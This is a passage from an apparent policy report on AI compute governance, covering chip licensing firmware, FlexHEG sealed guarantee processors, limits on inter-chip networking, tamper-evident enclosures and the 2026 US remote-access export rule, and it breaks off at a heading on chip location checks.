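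The authority cannot tell from licence renewals which chips are working together, because a chip's meter does not record which job its operations belong to. Licences therefore suit a joint cap on all computation better than a cap on a single run, since enforcing the latter requires evidence from outside the chip.

Judging what the compute is for also has to happen off the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which Petrie co-wrote, suggests granting licences for very large training runs to developers who have passed an audit. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) divides the work in the same way, with a slow process that decides what to allow and signs a licence, and a fast one on the chip that counts usage without contacting anyone. Judgements about harm are made off the device. But a developer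 who got a simple usage licence for inference could use it for training. Petrie suggests later versions could tie a licence to particular models or approved workloads.

Manufacturers could instead fix a chip's purpose when they make it. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed replacing today's accelerators with "inference-only" chips for perhaps ten years. Wesley Holliday, one of them, told Nautilus (*There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*) that these chips would restrict certain operations that training needs, so that even large numbers of them could not train a new frontier model efficiently. Some might have an approved model wired into the circuit. According to *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article in Mint by members of the group, such chips already exist but appeal to few buyers while new models keep replacing old ones.

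### How licences can fail

Flaws in firmware are the easiest weakness to exploit on a large scale, because one discovery may work on every chip of the same model. If a signed version has a flaw, owners can keep exploiting it indefinitely by never installing the fix. Petrie recommends independent testing before release, rewards for people who report flaws, and attestation so that a regulator can confirm which version a chip will accept. Attestation could also discourage owners from hoarding licences, if the regulator required proof that they had used their old ones before issuing more. Ansari thinks signed firmware and a properly enforced startup check could, in principle, stop most commercial cheats.

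Physical attacks cost more because the attacker has to repeat them on each chip. Petrie concedes that the firmware design is vulnerable to them, and Ansari cites a RAND analysis that found the H100's security features do not protect the GPU itself from physical attack. Embedded blocks should make these attacks more expensive. Petrie designed them to stop a secret project with $1 billion from unlocking at least 10,000 chips. Such a project could spend an average of at most $100,000 per chip, so the blocks only need to make unlocking each chip cost more than that.

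States are more dangerous. Ansari considers it implausible that a state could alter thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a backdoor added during design or manufacture. In reply, Petrie proposes auditing the design and taking apart a random sample of finished chips. If 1% of the chips had a backdoor that inspectors could recognise, the inspectors would need to examine about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding one. For chips that operators already have, CNAS suggests tamper-evident hardware and occasional inspections. Rivals would have to agree to let the inspectors in.

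A thief with the authority's private signing key could issue unlimited licences without attacking any chip. In the firmware design, the manufacturer's key is just as sensitive, because it can make altered firmware look genuine. Petrie suggests keeping keys in secure hardware, requiring several parties to sign, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Separate keys matter most for embedded blocks, because a firmware update can replace a compromised public key but not one wired into the circuit. *Resourced Authority* also proposes a maximum, fixed in the chip, that no licence can exceed. This would limit the damage from one forged licence, although the thief could sign another. Losing the keys would be as serious as leaking them, because every chip would eventually stop for good, so the authority would need backups in several places.

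The hardest problem may be the chips that already exist. Epoch AI counts roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Owners could install licensing firmware on some of them, and Petrie suggests making this a condition of warranties and of favourable treatment for future chip purchases. But smugglers and hostile states would have no reason to comply. New hardware would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it and another four years before enough licensed chips were in use.

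Unlicensed chips' share of computing power would shrink as new chips were added. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip required a licence, unlicensed chips would provide half the total after 10 months and about 6% after 40 months, even if none were retired. But a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would stay fixed, and at the chip speed assumed for the four operators, 200,000 unlicensed chips, about 1% of Epoch's count, could reach it in two weeks. The inference-only proposal would phase out older chips once replacements were available. Rivals would then have to prove that they had surrendered all their older chips, and a state able to make its own accelerators could leave out the licence check.

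## Sealed servers and limits on networking between chips

The traffic between chips shows which job a calculation belongs to, which a chip's own meter does not. A device on the connections between chips can also cut a chip off from the others. Some proposals put a sealed monitoring processor on these connections, while others only restrict which chips can exchange data quickly.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed case

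The most detailed design of the first kind is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a three-part study of it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the design's two main components. A guarantee processor, a small auxiliary computer, monitors the accelerator and applies agreed rules. A secure enclosure surrounds both the processor and the accelerator and either shows signs of tampering or reacts to it.

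In the layout that Petrie and Aarne favour, all data and instructions on their way to the accelerator pass through the guarantee processor or a buffer that it can read. The guarantee processor also encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure, which lets it control the accelerator's partners. A group of machines would connect as follows:

1. The operator declares which devices need to send data to which others.
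2. Each guarantee processor looks up its recipients' public keys, either in a local table or by asking an outside authority, which can refuse.
3. It generates a random key for its outgoing data and sends that key to each approved recipient, encrypted so that only the recipient can read it.
4. The recipients use the key to decrypt the data that follows.

If the devices have to query an outside authority, that authority learns the size of every cluster before work begins, whereas using local tables reveals nothing to outsiders.

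Petrie and Aarne think the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the datacentre, is the most promising place for a first version. Operators can replace it without altering the accelerator, and modern cards already encrypt traffic. They roughly estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, would take the equivalent of only about 3% of the chip's computing power. Encrypting what it sends over the slower connection to the wider network would take about 0.5%.

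Companies already sell sealed cryptographic processors, but an AI accelerator is harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or coolant has to cross the boundary. The enclosure could hold one chip, a server or a whole rack. Large enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip, but someone has to open them when a part fails. If each accelerator had a 1% chance of failing in a year, a sealed rack of 72 would have a 52% chance of at least one failure a year. The operator could install spare accelerators and leave the broken ones inside.

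Petrie and Aarne estimated that an outside team with $10–100 million could develop a working version of FlexHEG, and could deploy it in two to four years if it fitted easily into existing servers. If chip makers had to build it into new accelerators, those would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older chips at the frontier. In April 2026, Ansari still classed FlexHEG as needing research and development.

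### Counting computation across chips

To enforce a cap on a single training run, the guarantee processors have to add up work done on many accelerators. Petrie and Aarne propose that each one keep a log of every accelerator whose work could have influenced the data it holds:

1. The operator switches the accelerator off and on again, which erases its memory. The guarantee processor takes a new session number and sets its own count to zero.
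2. As the accelerator works, the guarantee processor raises that count.
3. Whenever it sends data to another accelerator, it attaches its entire log.
4. The recipient copies any entries it lacks. If both logs have an entry for the same accelerator, it keeps the higher count.

The sum of the entries is the total computation used to produce the data. Keeping the entries separate prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator X performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to Y, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. The true total is 3,000, but if each device kept only a running total, X would add the 3,000 reported by Y to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, X already has its own 2,000 in the log and adds only Y's 1,000.

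An entry takes about 30 bytes, so a log covering a million accelerators is about 30 megabytes. This is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange, but it would slow down short, frequent messages unless some devices summarised the log for others. A full record of every operation would be far less practical because it would grow by about a gigabyte per second on a cluster of 100,000 accelerators.

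This method would catch the developer in the earlier example, who trained one model at operators A, B and C in turn. The partly trained model would arrive at C with a signed log showing 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and C's devices would stop the run after another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The operators would not have to pool their customer records.

The developer might instead strip off the log and load the model at B as if it were ordinary training data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor would record a fingerprint of all data from outside. It would accept the data only if an auditor had inspected it, or if someone had published the same fingerprint, say, at least three months earlier. A developer who wanted 10²⁷ FLOP under a cap of 10²⁶ would then need ten runs with a three-month wait between each, or more than two years in waits alone. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter freely as long as the device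 kept track of the total.

Developers could also get around the cap by training several smaller models and combining them into one system that sends each question to the most suitable model. No single log would record more compute than the limit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that smaller components would make the system less capable, so regulators could compensate with a lower threshold. That is plausible, but nobody knows how much lower the threshold would have to be.

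The count also depends on measuring each accelerator correctly. A guarantee processor could read the accelerator's counters, analyse the programs sent to it or estimate operations from power use. It could also repeat a random sample of the accelerator's calculations and compare the answers. For Nvidia's Blackwell chips, Petrie and Aarne suggest a guarantee processor about as powerful as one of the accelerator's 192 processing units.

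### Changing the rules

Rules for today's models may not suit later ones, so the devices have to accept updates. In the FlexHEG design, a device installs an update only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. The device ignores signatures from unknown parties and counts each party only once. Adjusting a number within an agreed range might require a simple majority, while replacing the whole system might require a larger one. The parties could also use an update to change who signs later updates.

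Owners could ignore an update they disliked. This does little harm if the devices only report on their use, because each report shows which rules the device applied. For devices that enforce the rules, Petrie and Aarne suggest adding expiring licences like those for chips. Each licence would name the oldest version of the rules it allows, so an owner with a three-month licence could delay a new rule by three months at most.

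Whoever issues the licences could shut down every device by refusing to renew its licence. A "baseline ruleset" would limit that power by always allowing some work, such as jobs on small clusters or models that the authorities had already approved. However, it would also let owners keep exploiting any mistake in the baseline, since nobody could force them to install a correction.

### The original vision and its problems

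David "davidad" Dalrymple, who conceived FlexHEG, originally wanted devices that enforced an internationally agreed set of rules on their own. They would never report to an authority, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Their software would be free of bugs and their enclosures impossible to breach. The rules would also restrict future rules, so that no later update could turn the devices into surveillance tools.

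*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by Dalrymple and co-authors, concludes that this is probably infeasible, at least for early versions. A device cannot observe intent, so when a model searches software for security flaws, for example, the computation may look the same whether the user means to repair them or exploit them. Researchers also cannot yet define many safety properties precisely enough for an automatic check. Some information must therefore reach human authorities.

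Nobody could justify fully trusting the physical security of a new enclosure until it had been widely used, so inspectors would have to visit the devices. They would need a register of the devices' owners and locations, which the original plan was meant to avoid. Restricting future updates would require a formal definition of terms such as "backdoor", as well as permanent firmware that was correct from the start. States might also see binding rules as violating their sovereignty.

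The co-authors therefore widened the definition of FlexHEG to include devices that only produce evidence for their owners to share, and devices whose owners accept rules for a fixed period and cannot withdraw early. Devices that enforce rules set by a group of states are now one option among several. The design still has to be open to inspection and updateable, and its basic functions must work without contacting anyone. The co-authors thought that reporting devices without forced updates would best preserve the privacy Dalrymple wanted. But these devices can only reveal a breach of a compute cap, so the parties would need some other way to deter it.

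### The fixed set

Counting operations might be unnecessary if regulators could limit how many chips work together. In 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, asked the public for technical ways to stop people from combining large numbers of controlled chips to train powerful models. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) interprets the request as a sign that the bureau wanted something more targeted than export bans, and notes that experts disagreed over whether such technical measures would work.

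One way to limit networking between chips is the "fixed set", which researchers at RAND described in 2024. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues explain that it assigns chips to a predefined group, or pod. Chips communicate at full speed within the pod but very slowly with anything outside it. Ansari cites a proposed limit of 1 gigabyte per second (GB/s) outside the pod. By comparison, NVLink on an H100 carries 900 GB/s.

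The slow links limit the size of a training job because of how developers usually train models. Each group of chips processes different examples and calculates how to change each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). The groups then average their results before the next step. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one set of changes takes up 200 gigabytes. Sending it takes about 0.2 seconds at 900 GB/s, but 200 seconds if the whole pod shares an outside link of 1 GB/s. If each step needs only a few seconds of calculation, chips working on the same job in different pods would spend nearly all their time waiting for data.

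The job therefore has to fit in one pod. At the chip speed assumed for the four operators, a pod of 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and a pod of 10,000 would need about nine and a half months. A limit on each chip cannot restrict the size of a job, because a developer can always spread the job over more chips. Under a fixed set, a company that buys more pods can run more jobs but not larger ones. A hospital could also use its pod indefinitely without renewing a licence.

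Chips in large clusters fail regularly, and they are hard to replace if membership of a pod is permanent. O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative in which each chip checks the cryptographic identity of its partners and communicates with only a limited number of them. A regulator can raise or lower this cap. This makes repairs easier, but it also means an attacker could raise the cap by forging an instruction.

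It is also unclear which component should apply the limit. Management software has information about the whole cluster, but the cluster's owner may be able to alter the software easily. Chips, network cards and switches are harder to alter, but each has information only about its direct connections. Encrypting the traffic and controlling the keys, as in FlexHEG, might solve this.

Tampering with a few devices could defeat the limit for an entire cluster, whereas defeating chip licences requires unlocking every chip. In the training method described above, pods only need to exchange averaged results, so one compromised device in each pod could pass these to the other pods. Ansari considers limits built into chips speculative, but thinks outside network equipment could be used to limit cluster size in the near term. He found no published analysis of what bandwidth limit would stop frontier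 training without harming other large computations.

### Training over slow links

Developers can also switch to low-communication training, in which each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps before combining its changes with those of the other pods. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites 2025 research in which such training achieved comparable performance with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. The paper predicts that fixed sets will offer modest benefits in the near term and become less effective as these training methods improve.

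Start-ups have already used low-communication training for models with up to 10 billion parameters, across continents and at ordinary internet speeds, according to earlier research that Ansari cited in April 2026. Larger runs may have followed. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. According to the same research, it was unclear how far such training could keep up with the frontier.

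Bandwidth may not constrain decentralised training. INTELLECT-1, one such run, synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. In that time, a 1 GB/s link can carry about 2.3 terabytes, enough to send one change for every parameter of a 1.1-trillion-parameter model. A 10-billion-parameter model would need an average of only 9 megabytes per second. A regulator could set the limit below that, but loading a finished model of the same size onto the pod would then take more than 38 minutes.

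FlexHEG's counting method should be more robust, because the log accompanies the data however slow the link is, though a developer could disguise the exchanges between pods as outside data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a delay of even a few seconds might be enough to hamper this kind of parallel training. But with synchronisation every 38 minutes, a ten-second delay would lengthen training by only 0.4%. A delay of months would stop it, but would also hold back legitimate new data that no auditor had approved.

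According to Ansari, Mueller argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so controlling it would require controlling all such infrastructure. Ansari also warns that if distributed training continues to scale, large runs could become hard to detect within a decade. O'Gara and colleagues expect distributed training to weaken licences and location checks less than limits on clusters, since licences and location checks apply to each chip wherever it is.

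### Hardware that rivals could both trust

All these designs assume that the hardware does what its makers claim. A state will hesitate to install a guarantee processor if it suspects that a rival has hidden a backdoor in it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes adoption as a bigger obstacle to hardware governance than technical feasibility, because leading AI states may see no reason to accept verification in their chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses several ways to make such hardware acceptable to both sides.

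The fastest option is to inspect a design that already exists. Experts from each side would review the documents and take apart randomly chosen chips to confirm that they match. But commercial chips are usually designed to resist weaker attackers, and their makers may have cut security testing to release them sooner. Open-source security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, avoid the secrecy around commercial products, though even a published design can contain a subtle weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG.

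Rivals could instead develop a new open design together and make each other justify every choice. This would make a deliberate weakness harder to insert, but would take longer. Aarne and Petrie think joint design may be most valuable for the enclosure, because engineers can check a processor's logic with formal methods but have no comparable way to prove that a physical barrier is secure.

If the two blocs cannot cooperate that closely, each could make its own guarantee processor. Every device would contain both processors and lock itself if their outputs differed. It would also have two enclosures, one inside the other. A third country could trust the device as long as it believed the blocs were not colluding. Duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. The larger drawback is that either bloc could sabotage the other's computing by making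 its own processor produce a different output, which would lock the device.

Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it good reason to make them strong. Building each other's guarantee processors would be dangerous, though, because a hidden flaw could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

An agreed design is not enough if the factory can make something else. Aarne and Petrie propose joint oversight of production, with cameras, staff from each bloc on site and random allocation of finished devices to customers. Inspectors would also examine perhaps one device in 1,000 in detail. If a batch contains n compromised devices that inspectors would recognise, their chance of finding at least one is:

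1 − 0.999ⁿ

This gives 63% for 1,000 compromised devices and 95% for 3,000, but only 0.1% for a single device.

### Tamper evidence and its limits

How strong an enclosure needs to be depends on the attacker. Ansari separates three kinds.

| Adversary | Likely attacks | Standard for the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Company avoiding fees or reports | Altering firmware, disguising workloads, exploiting flaws in licence checks | Cheating costs more than complying |
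| Well-funded non-state group | Extracting keys by measuring power use, disturbing the voltage to corrupt a check | Cheating costs more than complying |
| State with a semiconductor laboratory | Editing circuits, reverse engineering, planting backdoors during manufacture | Tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find |

Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for states, and compares it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has broken its commitments. Making hardware tamper-proof against a state may not be possible anyway. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

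A secret training run needs thousands of chips, and tampering on that scale is hard to hide. If a state had opened 5,000 of its 100,000 enclosures, inspectors who examined 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided the damage was visible. Tamper-evident enclosures are also simpler to build, since they probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing seals and cameras to AI datacentres would take 2 to 10 person-years of work. However, some older seals may be unreliable, since people have reportedly defeated seals from the Cold War.

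Inspecting a sample of devices works poorly when compromising a few is enough to cause harm. Aarne and Petrie point out that an attacker might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, which could then run on unmonitored chips. A few altered devices could also bridge the pods in a fixed set. In the encrypted clusters described above, each sender uses the same key for all its recipients, so one compromised recipient could impersonate the sender and falsify its log.

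Inspectors may also find broken seals too late to stop a forbidden training run. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, so a state could finish the run between quarterly inspections. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking past use but not for guaranteeing future use. For that, they want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator when someone breaks in, for example by discharging capacitors through it or by triggering thousands of tiny one-way switches in its circuits. A false alarm would destroy an expensive chip, and a capable state might still disable the mechanism before it triggers.

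Inspectors might learn of a breach sooner, perhaps within hours, if each device regularly sent a signed signal that its enclosure was intact. They would investigate any device that went silent, but a state that had already decided to leave the agreement would have no reason to let them in.

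## The US remote-access rule: datacentre operators as gatekeepers

The US remote-access rule relies on datacentre operators to find out who rents their machines, and on suppliers to withhold hardware when a renter's identity means the supplier needs a licence. It requires no new chips or sealed enclosures. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposed in 2024 that cloud companies act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. The rule gives operators a similar job, but for the narrower purpose of keeping computing power from companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

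### The gap in the chip controls

Since 2023, US rules have restricted sales of advanced chips to those companies even when the chips go to a third country. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that the restrictions also cover the companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

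Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that export controls did not cover the sale of computing capacity over a network. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of AI chips while demand in China fell sharply. Datacentres in the region were selling computing time to Chinese customers, and smugglers probably took some of the chips into China.

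BIS (2026) announced the rule in mid-November as a way to stop such arrangements from circumventing the limits on physical shipments. It is an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public has commented on it. It came into force on 19 November 2026, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

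### How the threshold works

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign datacentre that it knows gives "covered" companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides each application case by case. National Law Review explains how to calculate TPP:

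TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation is one multiplication and one addition, and the factor of two counts both. An H100 can perform 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, counted this way, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual figures:

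H100s at the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

The 758th H100 therefore crosses the threshold. With Nvidia's newer B300, the 223rd chip does.

A cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of frontier training. At the chip speed assumed for the four operators, it would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation that BIS never enforced and has rescinded, would have let each customer receive more than twice that cluster's TPP each year without a licence.

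The threshold limits capacity and has no time period. On a literal reading, renting out 800 H100s for a weekend would exceed it, while renting out 700 for five years would not. It also seems to apply to the total across a datacentre's covered customers, so eight Chinese companies with 100 H100s each would together exceed it.

The rule's text does not cover chips inside the United States, because they have not been exported, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting computing power at an American site.

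BIS has also given a new reading of the 2023 restriction, which applies to chips exported "for an entity" based in a covered country. BIS now argues that this always included datacentres where such a company remotely uses more than half of the total compute, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The two tests catch different cases:

| Size of datacentre | Rented to one Chinese company | More than 12 million TPP? | More than half the compute? |
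|---|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s | 400 H100s (6.3 million TPP) | No | Yes |
| 2,000 H100s | 400 H100s (6.3 million TPP) | No | No |
| 10,000 H100s | 4,000 H100s (63.3 million TPP) | Yes | No |

Earlier in November, Nvidia had told operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. The operator with 10,000 chips could follow that instruction and still exceed the new threshold five times over.

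### Checking the customer's customers

At the time of sale, the supplier is responsible for finding out whom the datacentre serves. "Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out, so a supplier cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. BIS expects the supplier to find out how the datacentre checks its own customers. If the datacentre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first, so by default the sale should not go ahead.

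BIS had already tried a similar approach for chips going to China itself. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that BIS made some licences conditional on the recipients screening their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

A customer's ownership is harder to check than its address. The threshold refers to a company's headquarters and ultimate parent, but the customer checks must also cover "direct or indirect ownership or control". For example, a Chinese investor that owns 30% of a Singaporean company and can appoint its chief executive may not be the company's parent in the usual sense, but Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be treating control as relevant too.

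BIS also wants the rule to cover a permitted customer that trains models for a covered company or supplies models to one. An operator would then need to know what its customer does with a finished model, perhaps months after training and on other machines.

### After the chips arrive

The restrictions still apply after delivery. If a datacentre later starts giving covered companies more than 12 million TPP, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this rule applies to whoever has the hardware, including an operator that played no part in importing it, and has no exception for American operators abroad. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn their customers about the rule.

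Datacentres that already provided "significant" computing power to covered companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". BIS did not define "significant", though A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests it probably means more than 12 million TPP. Applying could be risky if covered companies used over half of a datacentre's compute, because BIS's new reading of the 2023 restriction implies that someone has already broken the law. BIS is asking violators to report themselves.

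The threat of future restrictions matters most to operators that want more US chips. BIS also does not monitor the machines directly. It relies on companies' records and disclosures and on its own investigations. Once the chips are running, an operator that takes on a forbidden customer can keep serving it until somebody notices.

### What an operator can observe

An operator can usually apply the threshold using only its billing records, but some cases are harder. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) mentions customers who share machines, workloads that move between connected sites, and intermediaries who hide the real user.

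When customers share chips, whether they exceed the threshold can depend on how the operator counts. Suppose a Chinese company and a Brazilian one use the same 1,500 H100s on alternate days. If the operator counts every chip the Chinese company can use, the total is 23.7 million TPP, nearly twice the threshold. If it counts average use, the total is 11.9 million, just below the threshold. The rule uses the word "access", which supports the larger figure.

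The exemption for "commercial recommender systems" is much harder to apply, because it depends on what the chips are computing. It covers systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, but not anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software. The supplier also has to report the arrangement to BIS. A company could rent a cluster to rank videos during the day and use it to train a language model at night. To detect this, the operator would have to rely on what the customer says or on indirect evidence such as power use and memory traffic.

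The workload classifiers described earlier use such evidence, but telling a recommender from a generative model in a commercial datacentre is a different task from the one that researchers tested them on. Even if a classifier were right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, most of its alarms could be false. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 supposedly exempt jobs break the rules:

correct alarms = 20 × 0.95 = 19

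false alarms = 980 × 0.05 = 49

Only 28% of the alarms would be correct. That might justify asking a customer for more evidence, but hardly cutting it off.

### One customer at three operators

Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s from each of three competing operators. Each operator has 2,000 chips, so the company uses only a fifth of each datacentre.

access at each operator = 400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP

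access at all three = 3 × 6,332,800 = 18,998,400 TPP

The total is 58% over the threshold, but no single operator comes close to it. BIS did foresee that one operator might split a customer's capacity between several sites, so the threshold also applies across "linked" datacentres, whose networks allow them to "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole", in the wording Legal 500 quotes. Digital links count as well as physical ones. Sharing a customer does not by itself make three competitors with separate networks "linked", so the threshold does not appear to apply to their combined total.

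The answer might change if the customer connected the three clusters itself, for example by using low-communication training to run one job on all 1,200 chips. BIS could argue that the customer's software had linked the datacentres. But each operator would see only traffic to an outside address, and the customer could encrypt that traffic. Neither the operators nor their suppliers would necessarily have the "knowledge" that makes a licence compulsory.

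Other parts of the rules might help in some cases. If each datacentre had only 700 chips, the customer would be using more than half of each, and BIS's reading of the 2023 restriction would apply. Ownership checks can show an operator that three of its customers belong to the same parent, but not what that parent rents elsewhere. BIS can also tell a particular company that it needs a licence for specified items because of the risk of a forbidden use. If BIS discovered the split, it could use this power to require licences for further shipments to the three operators.

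The chip supplier may be the first to notice. If one company sold servers to all three operators, it would receive information about customer checks from each. However, an operator can describe how it checks customers without listing their bookings, and the supplier has to judge unlinked datacentres separately.

### What operators would have to share

To detect the common customer, operators would have to tell a common body, for each large rental, the customer's ultimate parent, the type and number of chips, and the dates. They would not have to reveal any code or data. The body could then add up each parent's access at any moment and, if it had the authority, lease out parts of the 12 million TPP.

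BIS already collects similar information about hardware. Suppliers that send chips to American-owned companies in certain countries without a licence must file monthly reports naming the parties, their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review (2026). If BIS required the same reports for rentals, it could find the three bookings with a simple search.

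Operators would have good reasons to object. A competitor that saw their customer lists would know whom to approach and could estimate each operator's spare capacity. Competition authorities are generally wary of rivals exchanging such details, because doing so makes it easier to divide up customers or coordinate prices. Disclosure could also harm customers, since a sudden booking of several thousand chips can reveal that a company is about to train a new model.

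Replacing the names with codes would give little protection. Few companies rent hundreds of accelerators, so anyone who knew the coding method could code all the likely names and compare the results. A better option might be secure multi-party computation, which uses cryptography to let several parties calculate a result without showing one another their figures. The operators could learn only that some parent company had crossed the threshold. These methods would not stop an operator from entering a false figure, and they would fail if two operators recorded the same parent under different names.

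Reporting only to BIS would keep the information from competitors. But it would also give the US government a detailed record of who uses foreign datacentres, which other governments might not accept.

### Several governments at one datacentre

A datacentre in Malaysia can face overlapping demands from different governments. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the eventual customers are, because BIS believes chips sent there are especially likely to end up with forbidden users. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files the monthly reports, but they still have to observe the 12 million TPP threshold. According to The Vanguard USA, the US Commerce Department has also said it will look for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond by restricting imports or blacklisting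 companies.

In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that datacentres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. From these figures Malaysia could tell how much hardware an operator has and roughly how busy it is, but not who is renting it, whereas BIS is asking mainly about customers. Comparing the two sets of records would be a useful check, since an operator that hid a large customer from BIS might still have to explain its chip imports and power use to Malaysia. Each government would need the other's cooperation to make the comparison.

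China objects to the controls themselves, and challenged earlier US chip restrictions at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 also forbids organisations from helping to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies, and allows those companies to sue in Chinese courts. A Malaysian operator with business in China could therefore be sued for turning away a Chinese customer to comply with the US rule, but could lose its supply of chips if it accepted the customer.

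If two governments both set limits, an operator can obey both by applying the stricter limit. But it cannot obey both if one forbids a job and the other forbids refusing it, and better scheduling software would not change that. Which government it obeys will probably depend on whether it needs American chips more than Chinese customers.

### The dispute over legal authority

BIS may also have lacked the power to make parts of this rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control exports of goods, software and technology, but BIS had previously advised that a company selling computing capacity was not sending the user any of these. WilmerHale notes that BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the 2018 law to remote access through cloud services. Congress has not passed the bill. If BIS needed it, as its support seemed to imply, it may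 have exceeded its authority by acting without it.

The best defence of the rule is that it still controls hardware. Formally, the licence is for sending or transferring chips, and the datacentre's customers only determine whether the supplier needs one. US export controls have long depended on how the recipient will use a product, and BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". This argument is fairly strong for new shipments but weaker for chips already abroad, because signing a new customer changes only who uses them. BIS's claim that the 2023 restriction covered remote users all along looks weaker still, given its earlier advice, and Morrison Foerster call its statements about past deployments "contestable".

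BIS's announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale took this wording as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule.

If a court accepted the rule only for new shipments, BIS could still stop suppliers from sending more chips to an operator with too many Chinese customers. But BIS could not require the operator to get a licence before renting those customers the chips it already had.

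## Chip location checks: the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

BIS can only hold a datacentre to limits on its customers if the chips are still there. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a shell company or distributor usually imports the chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears.

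A location check could alert BIS without an inspector's visit. It can run on every chip, but in the American proposals one vendor, Nvidia, would operate it for its own chips, and one government would decide where they may be.

### Measuring distance by delay

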